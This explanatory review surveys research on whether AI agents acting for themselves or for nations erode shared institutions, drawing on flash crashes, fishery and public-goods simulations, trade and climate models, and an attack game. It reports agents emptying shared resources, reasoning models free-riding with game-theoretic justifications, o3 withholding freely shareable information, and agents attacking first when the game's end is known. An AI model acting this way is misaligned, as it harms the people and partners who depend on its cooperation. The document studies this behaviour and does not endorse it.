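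He also warned that self-learning algorithms might manipulate markets and that AI agents might move customers' deposits out of a bank at the first sign of trouble. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a major risk. That figure includes fears about cyberattacks and a fall in AI companies' shares, so it is a poor measure of concern about trading agents. American Banker's *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) quotes experts who thought agent-driven runs possible but unlikely for now, because of technical obstacles and because most people rarely move their money.

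The Bank of England reached similar conclusions in its November 2026 assessment, where its committee thought that agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to react. According to Business Quarter, this could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. The Bank also pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. Earlier that month, committee member Jonathan Hall had warned that trading agents might collude or threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

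These warnings are informed, but they rest mainly on reasoning and on the older crashes. The Bank is trying to get better evidence, and told Parliament in April 2026 that it was running simulations to study herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Its Project Logos, a joint effort with the BIS, has AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets.

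### Why most of the prices came back

Flash crashes support one part of the case against national AI agents. They show that systems with ordinary goals can together produce an outcome none of their owners wanted, and do so faster than people can respond. They are much weaker evidence of erosion, or lasting damage to a shared institution.

Prices recovered because investors could profit from restoring them. An investor who bought pounds at $1.15 and sold them at $1.24 made about 8% within minutes. No one earns a similar profit by restoring a broken trade agreement. If one government's agent recommends a tariff and another's recommends retaliation, both tariffs may stay for years after the original reason has gone. A country that has left a payment system may have to negotiate again before it can return.

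On the other hand, most government policy moves too slowly for a true flash crash. A tariff usually needs a legal basis, a published list of goods and customs officers to collect it. These steps give people many chances to interrupt a chain of retaliation, though they may not use them. The comparison fits best where a state itself trades in fast markets. Central banks do this when they defend a currency or manage reserves, and they did it in the rush out of the pound in 1931.

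The traders in these crashes were private firms seeking profit, not an advantage for a country, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether national self-interest makes matters worse. State agents could also trade on a larger scale. A large central bank can buy enough foreign currency or enough of its own country's bonds to end a panic, which few private traders could do, but it could also sell enough to start one.

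Brief crashes could plausibly do lasting harm in two ways. The first is a loss of confidence. The BIS working group noted that flash events had usually been short and had not immediately threatened financial stability, but were occurring in more markets than before and might undermine trust. The second concerns market makers, the firms that keep a market liquid. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that high-frequency traders impose a small cost on slower market makers by getting ahead of them. Market makers then hold smaller inventories to limit their losses, which leaves the market less able to absorb the next large sale.

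If that is right, liquidity resembles a common-pool resource that fast traders deplete a little every day, and a crash shows everyone how little is left. But Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure this effect directly, because the CFTC stopped sharing the data with academics after their first results appeared.

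## Do AI agents exhaust a shared resource in simulations?

Kirilenko and colleagues suspected that fast traders slowly drain a market's liquidity, but they could not measure the loss. In a simulation, researchers can measure exactly how much of a shared resource, usually fish, is left after every move. Most language models available in early 2024 caught all the fish in a simulated lake within two months of game time. Several newer models can keep the lake stocked for a whole game, but groups of agents still tend to exhaust a shared resource when it is scarce, when it regrows unpredictably, or when many agents draw on it.

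### The fishery

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built the standard test, which they named GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Every month follows the same steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and all five catches happen at once.
2. Everyone learns what each agent took.
3. The agents discuss the situation in ordinary language. They can agree on limits, but nothing forces them to keep to these.
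4. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons.

The game ends after 12 months, or earlier if the stock falls below 5 tons and the lake collapses. The five agents are copies of one model with identical instructions, which Piatti and colleagues worded to avoid encouraging greed or cooperation. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

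The *sustainability threshold* is the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. If the stock is h and the remaining fish multiply by g, it is the largest x for which

g(h − x) ≥ h

Since the fish double, g is 2 and the threshold is half the stock. In a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent. An agent that takes only slightly more than this can do a lot of damage, as the last column shows.

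| Month | Each agent takes 10 tons | Each agent tries to take 12 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock 100, catch 50 | Stock 100, catch 60 |
| 2 | Stock 100, catch 50 | Stock 80, catch 60 |
| 3 | Stock 100, catch 50 | Stock 40, catch 40 |
| 4 to 12 | Stock 100, catch 50 a month | No fish |
| Total per agent | 120 tons | 32 tons |

One agent can still gain by overfishing. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. The stock falls to 40 tons and regrows only to 80. To let the lake refill, the group must limit its next catch to 30 tons, or 6 each instead of 10. The greedy agent has gained a net 6 tons, while the others have each lost 4. A ton left in a depleted lake becomes two tons a month later, but an agent that shares equally with four others gets only 0.4 tons of it. A selfish agent therefore has reason to hold back only if it expects its greed to lead the others to take more.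 In that case it could lose a lot, because if the group empties the lake in the first month, each agent gets just 20 tons in total.

### What the first agents did

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, running each five times in each of the three versions of the simulation. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most of the others never succeeded, and several used up the resource in the first month of every run. All of these models are now obsolete, so the rates are only of historical interest.

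The agents failed partly because the models were bad at choosing a sustainable harvest. When Piatti and colleagues asked models in isolation how much to harvest, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that were better at this, and at working out the sustainable threshold from their beliefs about the other agents, kept the resource going for longer. Discussion made up for some of the weakness because agents used it to agree on limits, and overuse rose by about 22% without it.

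Piatti and colleagues also tried *universalization*, which means asking "What if everybody does that?" before acting. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. This is weaker evidence for moral reasoning than it appears, because the sentence gave the agents the sustainable amount, so they didn't have to do the hardest calculation themselves.

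One variation included an agent much like a state-aligned optimizer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half, but in some runs the other four persuaded the newcomer to take less. Because only one agent was selfish and the other four were neutral, this is a mild test of a world in which every government has a selfish agent.

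### What has changed since 2024

A year later, students in Amsterdam repeated the fishery with three runs per model. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 survived every run. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 caught almost exactly the ideal 120 tons per agent. GPT-4o caught only 71 tons because it left far more fish in the lake than it needed to.

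GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, emptied the lake in the first month. With the universalization sentence, it scored a perfect 120 tons, so it had probably overfished because it failed to predict the consequences, not because it put its own catch first. Changing the scenario also helped most of the models that had failed in the fishery. They succeeded when Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with household rubbish that agents had to clear, even though the mathematics was equivalent.

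Universalization also works for programs that use no language. In *Kant-Q* (2026), when a reinforcement-learning program learned one action for all agents, each agent caught the full 120 tons. Other learning programs also sustained the same fishery, but their agents averaged 113 tons and shared the catch unequally.

Researchers have mostly tested the smaller, cheaper models of 2025 and 2026, partly to control costs, so the published results may not describe the strongest current systems. An exception is GPT-5, which lasted all 12 rounds with the highest possible efficiency in every run of the basic game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026). But GPT-4o-mini also survived every run of that game, where restraint is easier than in GovSim because the group earns most by extracting nothing.

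The simulation in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) more closely resembled the situation of self-interested states. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 played households with spare electricity by day and a shortage at night. Each could store power privately, add to a shared reserve, draw from it, or cut its own use. The reserve regrew fastest when it was partly full. The agents could not communicate, and each was instructed to maintain its own supply but not to protect the reserve.

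All three models preserved the reserve when its fastest regrowth could meet their combined shortage. When the shortage exceeded that regrowth by 20%, they overdrew the reserve. Over the first 12 rounds, they requested between 1.04 and 1.48 times the fastest regrowth, and between rounds 5 and 7 the reserve fell below the level at which it regrew fastest. The same agents then suffered power shortages.

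Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that perfectly rational, selfish households would have sustained the reserve if they valued electricity in the next round at 95% of electricity now. The models behaved like more impatient households. Their poor foresight did more harm than their self-interest, much as countries in the earlier devaluation example lost most when they noticed only half the damage. A more capable agent with the same selfish instruction might therefore do better.

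Foresight is harder when a resource regrows unpredictably. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, put eight agents in a GovSim lake where the fish stock was multiplied each round by a random number between 1 and 3. GPT-4o had survived every run with Curvo and colleagues' fixed doubling, but here it never lasted the six rounds. When the agents elected a leader each round to propose a policy and report on the catches, they survived about 60% of the time.

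Besides introducing leadership, Faulkner and colleagues gave the candidates different characters, from altruistic to competitive, and voters favoured the cooperative ones. GPT-4o groups with a permanently competitive leader collapsed almost immediately. Kindleberger's single stabilizer would presumably also need the right objective.

Larger groups are also at greater risk. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for shared-resource games, with either "collective" or "selfish" instructions. They then simulated 512 users who could switch to a model and an instruction that had earned someone else more. In the common-pool game, the results depended heavily on how many users shared each resource:

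| Users sharing each resource | Users with selfish instructions at the end | Group earnings (0% = worst possible, 100% = best) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 91% |
| 64 | 81% | 15% |

When groups were small, a few of them happened to consist entirely of cooperative users and did so well that others copied them. If governments also copy the agents of more successful rivals, this result is more encouraging for a currency agreement among four large economies than for a resource that every country can draw on. Unlike real governments, however, the strategies could not communicate.

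### Agents that write their own laws

The limits that agents agree on in GovSim are not binding. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) introduces GovSim-SelfGovern, a version in which agents can make binding laws. An agent proposes a law as a short computer program, such as one that caps every catch at 10 tons. A checker first runs the program on a copy of the game to test what it would change, and the agents then vote. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until they repeal it. Laws can fine agents, redistribute savings or permanently expel a member.

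Rehm also made the game harsher. Each of the five agents needs 7 tons a round, or 35 in total. An agent that falls short and has no savings left starves and leaves the game. In two of the three conditions, the lake's capacity also shrinks. Rehm ran eight models five times in each condition, and counted a run as a success if the group reached the twelfth round and nobody had starved.

| Condition | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch | Success without laws | Success with laws |
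|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 tons | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| No slack | Falls to 65 | 32.5 tons | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help under abundance, but the gain could be due to chance after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21). They hardly helped under scarcity. The lake's sustainable catch of 28 tons could feed exactly four agents, so expelling one early would have saved the rest.

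Across the three conditions, 17% of the agents' 2,171 proposals would have expelled someone named on the ballot. Only 1.6% of those proposals passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. Rehm therefore concludes that the obstacle was ratifying expulsions rather than proposing them.

To find out why, Rehm took one expulsion law and varied what the voters saw. The law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent to be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the ballot named no one and the expulsion would come only in a later round. Most voters in the second case knew they were approving an expulsion. Even when they saw only a one-line summary, two thirds mentioned the expulsion in their explanations.

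Voting was only part of the problem. In the condition of fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 proposed laws that named the agents to be expelled would have removed at least two, so the voters had good reason to reject many of them. When Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, the success rate rose only to 15%. Two other changes each raised it to 27.5%. One was to give the agents extended reasoning, and every group that then succeeded expelled members. The other was to give the group a treasury of 100 units at the start, and ten of the eleven groups that succeeded kept all five members. The shared fund spared these groups a painful vote, and international emergency credit has roughly the same purpose.

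Agents could also die from fishing too cautiously. When fish were abundant and there were no laws, groups of Mistral Large 3 agents never overfished, and the lake lasted all 12 rounds in every run. But on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived, because the others had not caught enough to live on.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

Monetary stability has to be maintained more than rationed, so a game in which agents contribute to a shared good may be a better comparison. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6, and everyone in the group got an equal share. Each token an agent contributed therefore returned only about 0.23 tokens (1.6 ÷ 7) to that agent.

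Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups. One had no sanctions. In the other, agents had another 20 tokens that they could keep or spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the agent being punished.

Suppose all seven agents join the group with sanctions. If everyone contributes fully and spends nothing on sanctions, each ends the round with 52 tokens. If one contributes nothing, it gets 67.4 and the others get 47.4. If each of the other six then spends one token to punish the free-rider, it drops to 49.4, less than the 52 it would have had by contributing. Each of the six would still prefer to leave the punishment to the others.

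Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary language models with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to contribute 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
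| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

The agents had no instruction to be selfish or cooperative. Those that drifted into free-riding often justified it with game theory. One o1-mini agent noted that a group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation and concluded that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The cooperative models wrote more about what the group would gain.

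The table supports the paper's title less than its extreme results suggest. On average, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, although the highest setting had only one run and behaviour varied widely. The two types of model also differ in much more than reasoning, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

How the models enforced cooperation may matter more for international rules. In the earlier experiment that inspired this one, people punished more often than they rewarded. Every model did the reverse, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Trade rules depend partly on the threat of retaliation, so an agent that avoids punishing violators might weaken those rules even if it never broke one itself.

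### Does capability help or harm cooperation?

Stronger models did better in the original GovSim, and extended reasoning helped Rehm's agents under scarcity. But reasoning models did worse in the public-goods game. Differences between the games explain much of this contrast.

The fishery simulation is partly a test of arithmetic, and the weakest models got the arithmetic wrong before selfishness became relevant. A model can be generous in the public-goods game without calculating a threshold, so extra reasoning there is more likely to reveal the benefits of free-riding.

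The gain from cooperating is also larger in the fishery than in the public-goods game. A year of restraint in the fishery gives each agent six times as much as emptying the lake at the start, while full cooperation in the public-goods game gives each agent only 30% more than universal free-riding. Agents in the public-goods game also receive 20 new tokens each round, regardless of how little they contributed before.

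Reputation also mattered less in the public-goods game, where agents could not talk and received new identifiers every round, so they could not build trust with a particular partner. In the fishing simulation, agents knew who had taken what and could complain about it.

In both games, a known final round would weaken cooperation further. If month 12 is the last, an agent has no reason to leave fish in the lake that month. If all five agents expect the others to empty the lake then, they have no reason to hold back in month 11 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. An agent that reasons better is more likely to reach this conclusion. Relations between states have no scheduled end, but a minister facing an election might give an agent an objective with a fixed end date.

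Instructions can outweigh all of this. In another of Rehm's tests, agents under fatal scarcity accepted their own expulsion 91% of the time when given a sentence about their duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when given one instructing them to follow their own interest. Agents serving single nations would have standing instructions similar to the second sentence.

Payoffs cannot explain every failure. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment with no conflict of interest. Ten agents each held information that the others needed for their tasks. Sharing it carried no penalty, and the agents were told to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 still reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%. Across eight models, general capability did not predict the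 score.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it was capable of the task. It reached only 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, because it withheld information it could have shared without any loss to itself. A small payment for each truthful answer improved the results of models with this problem. Capability and willingness to cooperate are evidently separate traits, so a government could not infer from a model's high capability score that it would cooperate.

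### From fish to currencies

These experiments show that agents can ruin a shared resource they will need later, even without being told to harm one another. This finding applies to some international institutions more than others.

The fishery most resembles a pool of emergency credit or the funds that banks use to settle payments, but that money returns when borrowers repay it and does not double every month. Countries weaken trade rules by violating them rather than by using them. Nobody knows how quickly trust in a currency recovers, so a finance ministry could not calculate a sustainable level of use. GPT-4o failed when regrowth was random, and a resource that nobody can measure would probably be harder to manage.

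GovSim also reveals everyone's catch each month. But governments can hide a subsidy or call a devaluation a response to recession, so an agent working for one government would often have to guess whether the others were cooperating.

Most studies also use copies of one model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), another GovSim experiment, does so to rule out differences in ability that might lead some agents to dominate or exploit others. Those differences would be part of the problem among states. Copies may also agree more easily because they analyse the situation in the same way.

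Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed different models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, playing together from the first month, survived all 12 months. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished at first but cut its catch after the others proposed a sustainable limit. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three survived. Four GPT-4-turbo agents, which had a perfect record when playing only with each other, lasted less than four months on average when grouped with one GPT-4o-mini agent. The danger was greatest in the first month, before the agents had talked. Rival governments can talk before they hand decisions to their agents.

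The fishery study also lacks a comparison with human officials, because Piatti and colleagues left games with people to future work. Their results therefore cannot show whether agents empty a lake faster than people would under the same rules. The public-goods game allows a rough comparison. People in the earlier experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, slightly less than Llama 3.3 70B and more than three times as much as o1-mini. A government's choice of model could therefore matter as much as its decision to replace officials with AI.

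## How do AI agents behave when each stands for a country?

The agents in the fishing games represented only themselves. In a few newer experiments, each agent acts for a country or region, or faces a rival that could strike first. Some of these agents pursued a national goal skillfully. Others kept free-riding under climate agreements that carried no penalty, or always attacked if they knew when the game would end. No published experiment measures whether a shared economic institution lasts longer under AI agents or under people.

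### Six countries trade

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) is the closest simulation so far. Six invented countries trade goods such as cobalt, machinery and vehicles over five years, in quarterly steps. Each country knows its own shortages and sales targets but has to guess the others'. It can change its import barriers or subsidise its industries on its own. Once a year, pairs of countries can also negotiate for up to 50 rounds over the importer's tariff and the share of its purchases it will give to one supplier.

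A larger share for one supplier means smaller shares for the rest. If an importer grants one partner a share q′, every other supplier's share becomes

old share × (1 − q′) ÷ (combined old share of all the other suppliers)

Suppose a country buys 20% of its machinery from A, 50% from B and 30% from C, and then signs a deal that gives A 40%. B and C split the remaining 60% in the same proportion as before, so B drops to 37.5% and C to 22.5%. Each has lost a quarter of its sales in that market through a deal it had no part in.

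Signing a deal does not guarantee delivery. If buyers request 150 units from a country that can produce only 100, the simulation rations the 100 among them. A new deal can therefore hurt another buyer, who now competes for the same goods.

Each agent tries to raise its own country's Economic Health Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Growth and the trade balance each make up 20% of the index. Unemployment, inflation, export targets and import targets make up 15% each. A trade surplus lowers the balance score as much as a deficit of the same size, and exporting more than the target lowers the export score. So although a better trade balance adds to growth, these agents have less reason to chase exports than an agent whose ministry wanted the largest possible surplus.

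Kong and colleagues compared five types of agent. One acted at random and another followed fixed rules, both without a language model. The other three used language models and reasoned step by step before acting. One of these had only its prompt, and one also remembered earlier talks in the same game. The most elaborate, TACTIC, kept profiles of its opponents, planned fallback offers, and revised its strategy after seeing the results of its deals. In each game, one type ran three countries and another ran the other three.

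| Agent | Agreement rate | Final index | Trade targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15% | 38.4 | 9.2% |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 | 28.4% |
| Plain prompting | 75% | 57.1 | 43.6% |
| Prompting with memory | 80% | 60.2 | 54.8% |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 | 71.3% |

Plain prompting produced many agreements, but some changed little. In one game, two countries reached a broad verbal deal on access for machinery, and the exporter's shortfall against its target shrank only from 24% to 21%. A narrower deal, with a specific share and a specific tariff cut, reduced the shortfall to 10%. TACTIC also improved with practice. Its index rose from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 games against the same type of opponent, while a version with no memory of earlier games finished at 65.2.

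All three language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, the small 2024 model that emptied the simulated lake in its first month. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would negotiate. The gap between plain prompting and TACTIC is more informative because both used the same model.

Kong and colleagues don't report total trade, the average tariff or a combined index for all six countries, in either their results or their appendix. For international public goods, this is the bigger problem, because TACTIC's higher score could come from deals that helped both sides or from market share taken from countries outside the deal. When the energy exporter's capacity halved, TACTIC's index also fell less than that of plain prompting, by 25% compared with 42%. This could be because TACTIC managed scarcity better, or because it secured energy that other countries then had to do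 without.

No game had TACTIC running all six countries, either. In the earlier example of four countries that could devalue their currencies, the first government to adopt an optimizer gained, and everyone was harmed once all four had one. *TradeWar* covers something like the first stage but not the second.

### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests newer models in a much simpler game. Two agents face a *security dilemma*, where each side might strike only because it fears that the other will. In each period, both choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best if it attacks while the other does nothing. Mutual peace is second best, mutual attack is third, and doing nothing while the other attacks is worst.

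The game lasts at most ten periods, but in the basic version the agents don't know the limit. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. Adding a third agent tests the old claim that a world with several great powers is less stable than one with two. Announcing that the game has exactly ten periods tests whether a known ending destroys cooperation. Adding a public message board tests whether talk helps when nothing forces agents to keep their promises. Each model played each version 20 times against copies of itself, and the table shows how many games ended in an attack.

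| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Knowing when the game would end had the clearest effect on the agents. Several reasoned backwards from the last period and concluded that they should attack at once. Agents in the fishery might reason the same way if they knew the final month. In 60 of the 80 games, an agent attacked in the first period. Even Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game, attacked in every run.

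A game with three agents is more likely to end in an attack partly because any of the three can launch one. But individual agents also became more aggressive. Chupilkin found that 49% of them attacked in the basic game and 62% in the three-agent game.

Attacks were less common in the games with a message board, even before the agents had read anything from each other. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was posted, and nearly all the attacks in both versions came in period 1. First-period attacks ended 51 of the 80 basic games and 33 of the 80 games with messages. Knowing that they would be able to talk, or having to write a public statement while they decided, seems to have been enough to make the agents more peaceful. Some of the later messages were inventive, such as a GPT-5 agent's proposal that either side should announce an attack a round in advance, so that neither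 had to fear a surprise.

These agents were named "Agent A" and "Agent B" and represented no country. The game also allows no retaliation or repair, whereas a government can withdraw a tariff. The game is therefore a better model of the rush out of the pound in 1931, when holders gained by selling first, than of a tariff dispute. The prompt ranked the outcomes without putting numbers on them, so an agent could not work out how much a long peace was worth. With numbers, the attack rates might be quite different.

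### Climate promises, with and without penalties

Climate simulations more closely resemble the upkeep of a public good, because each country pays for its own emission cuts while every country benefits. They are also the only experiments here that measure what happens to the shared good. Their agents are reinforcement-learning programs that do not use language.

The best-known simulation is RICE-N, which adds negotiation to a standard model of the world's economy and climate. As Rawat describes it, each region chooses every five years how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to import and which tariffs to charge. Its reward depends on its own people's consumption. An early paper on it, *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022), stressed that regions may reach agreements but no central authority can make them comply.

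Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, tested two ways of negotiating:

- In *Bilateral Negotiation*, each region tells every other region how far it will cut its own emissions and what cut it wants in return. A region that accepts several proposals must meet the highest figure among them.
- In *Basic Club*, regions that accept a common minimum cut form a club. Regions outside it face a tariff that grows with the gap between their own cuts and the club's minimum.

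Both slowed the rise in temperature with only a small drop in production, and both spread the cost of cutting emissions more evenly than when regions did not negotiate. According to Rawat, the club sustained itself without a world authority in the settings that Zhang and colleagues tried. Self-interested agents can evidently maintain a public good if the rules make free-riding expensive. But the club does this by restricting trade, so it protects one international public good while somewhat weakening another. A uniform border tariff can also act as a carbon tax on poorer regions.

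All regions in RICE-N use the same neural network, although each feeds its own data into it. This may make cooperation easier than it would be among real governments, which would probably train their agents separately and keep them secret.

In a successor from October 2026, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira looked more closely at enforcement. They simulated four identical countries from 2016 to 2085, each with its own learning program. Every year the countries propose emission cuts to one another, accept or reject the proposals, and then decide what to do. A country that does less than it promised is penalized. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues tested four penalty levels and trained the agents three times at each.

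They also calculated what would happen if all four countries made the same fixed effort every year. The table gives the combined cost, in the simulation's own units, of climate damage and climate policy when damages are moderate.

| Penalty for a broken promise | Combined cost | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 to 89.5 | – |
| Low | 85.1 to 85.9 | 5 to 15 of 69 |
| Medium | 85.3 to 85.6 | None |
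| High | 85.7 to 88.5 | None |
| Equal fixed effort, no negotiation | 87.1 | – |

Without a penalty, the self-interested agents did worse than the fixed plan. With a low or medium penalty, they did better than the plan. A high penalty also prevented broken promises, but partly because agents avoided ambitious ones, and at least one agent accepted no proposals.

A further test shows why free promises failed. When one country did less than its equal share, its own cost fell by 0.09, while the cost to each of the other three rose by about 0.09. The country gained less than a third of what the others lost in total, but it had no reason to take their losses into account.

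When the agents pursued their own countries' interests without penalties, their combined cost was about 1% above that of the fixed plan if climate damages were low, and 8 to 10% above it if damages were high. Some of this extra cost may come from poor learning rather than skilled pursuit of self-interest, because under high damages even the country that did best was worse off than it would have been under the fixed plan. Three runs with four identical countries are not enough to tell which it was. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and make no numerical predictions about real countries.

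In JUSTICE, another recent climate simulation, regions have no national self-interest because they all share a single reward that combines a cooler planet with higher world output. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduces JUSTICE, acknowledges that the model leaves out the bargaining and conflicting aims of real negotiations. It therefore cannot show whether national agents would cooperate. However, researchers could make a useful comparison by running the same regions once with national rewards and once with a shared one.

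### Would the name of a country matter?

An agent that represents France has a role as well as an objective, and the role may affect its choices more. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four small open models play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. In 12 of their 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured pollution, in that no player could gain by switching alone if all four chose the dirty option.

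In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's games, groups of agents almost never reached the polluting outcome when each agent had a description of its role and motives, even if they also had the full table of payoffs. With the payoffs but no descriptions, the two Qwen models reached that outcome in 65 to 90% of games, while the Llama and Mistral models still did not.

These were roles within one society, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Still, the result casts doubt on any experiment that changes an agent's title and its objective together. Kong and colleagues told TACTIC that it was its country's chief trade strategist. If such an agent bargains hard, it may be pursuing its score or imitating how strategists behave in its training text. A ministry could therefore change its agent's behavior accidentally, just by rewording the job description.

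*AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026), a book chapter that the American research organisation RAND summarises on its website, gives the most dramatic picture of national agents but has the weakest evidence. It imagines governments whose AI models mostly play against other governments' models. Mazarr gave strategy scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had them react to one another's moves. Afterwards, he expected agents to trade dozens of moves a day in search of an advantage. He also found that models that recognised the risk of escalation could still be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves.

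Mazarr calls this anecdotal, since he used only a few models and a fairly small number of scenarios. His concern about speed is consistent with past flash crashes, but none of the other experiments tests it, because their agents act only once per period.

### The experiment that is missing

The simulations with fixed rules differ in ways that make their results hard to combine.

| Simulation | Whom each agent serves | What the agents share | Do promises bind? | Outcome measured |
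|---|---|---|---|---|
| TradeWar | One country | Markets and limited supplies | Signed terms take effect automatically | Each side's national index |
| Attack game | Itself | Peace | No | Whether and when anyone attacks |
| RICE-N | One region | The climate | Accepted proposals set a minimum cut | Temperature, output and how evenly costs fall |
| Four-country climate game | One country | The climate | Only through penalties | National and combined costs, temperature |
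| JUSTICE | All regions | The climate | No bargaining | Temperature and world output |

*TradeWar* covers the right subject but doesn't measure the shared system. The climate games do measure it, but they use programs quite unlike the language models a ministry would probably buy. None of the five studies includes human players, so they can't show whether AI agents do more damage than officials would.

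A better experiment could start from *TradeWar* and add an institution that can wear out. Let H stand for the health of the trade rules, from 0 to 1. Every quarter it recovers a little and then falls with each broken commitment:

next H = H + 0.05 × (1 − H) − 0.02 × (number of broken commitments)

All trade would then fall in proportion with H, because firms invest less in exports when they cannot rely on the rules. If H starts at 1 and the six countries together break one commitment a quarter, H falls to 0.74 after five years. It falls to 0.49 if they break two a quarter and to 0.23 if they break three. The numbers are invented, but the agents face a real dilemma, because a country that breaks a commitment keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the damage.

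Four groups would separate the possible causes:

| Group | Who decides | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | Represent your country, with no further guidance |
| 2 | People | Maximise your country's index and nothing else |
| 3 | AI agents | Maximise your country's index and nothing else |
| 4 | AI agents | The same, but count other countries' results at a tenth of your own |

If H falls further in group 3 than in group 2, AI agents damage the institution more than people given the same instruction. If H falls equally in those two groups and less in group 1, the narrow instruction causes the damage, whether people or AI agents follow it. Group 4 would show whether a little concern for foreigners protects the rules as much as it did in the devaluation example. Researchers should pay the people in group 2 according to their country's index, because otherwise those people may not take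 the instruction seriously.

The earlier results suggest several precautions. No player should know when the game will end. Half the groups should use real country names and half neutral labels, with the same payoffs, to test whether the names change how players behave. The AI groups should cover several current models, with some groups mixing them, because Chupilkin's four models ranged from never attacking to attacking in almost every game. In further games, countries could switch from people to AI agents one at a time. This would show whether early adopters gain at the others' expense and whether any gain lasts once every country has switched.

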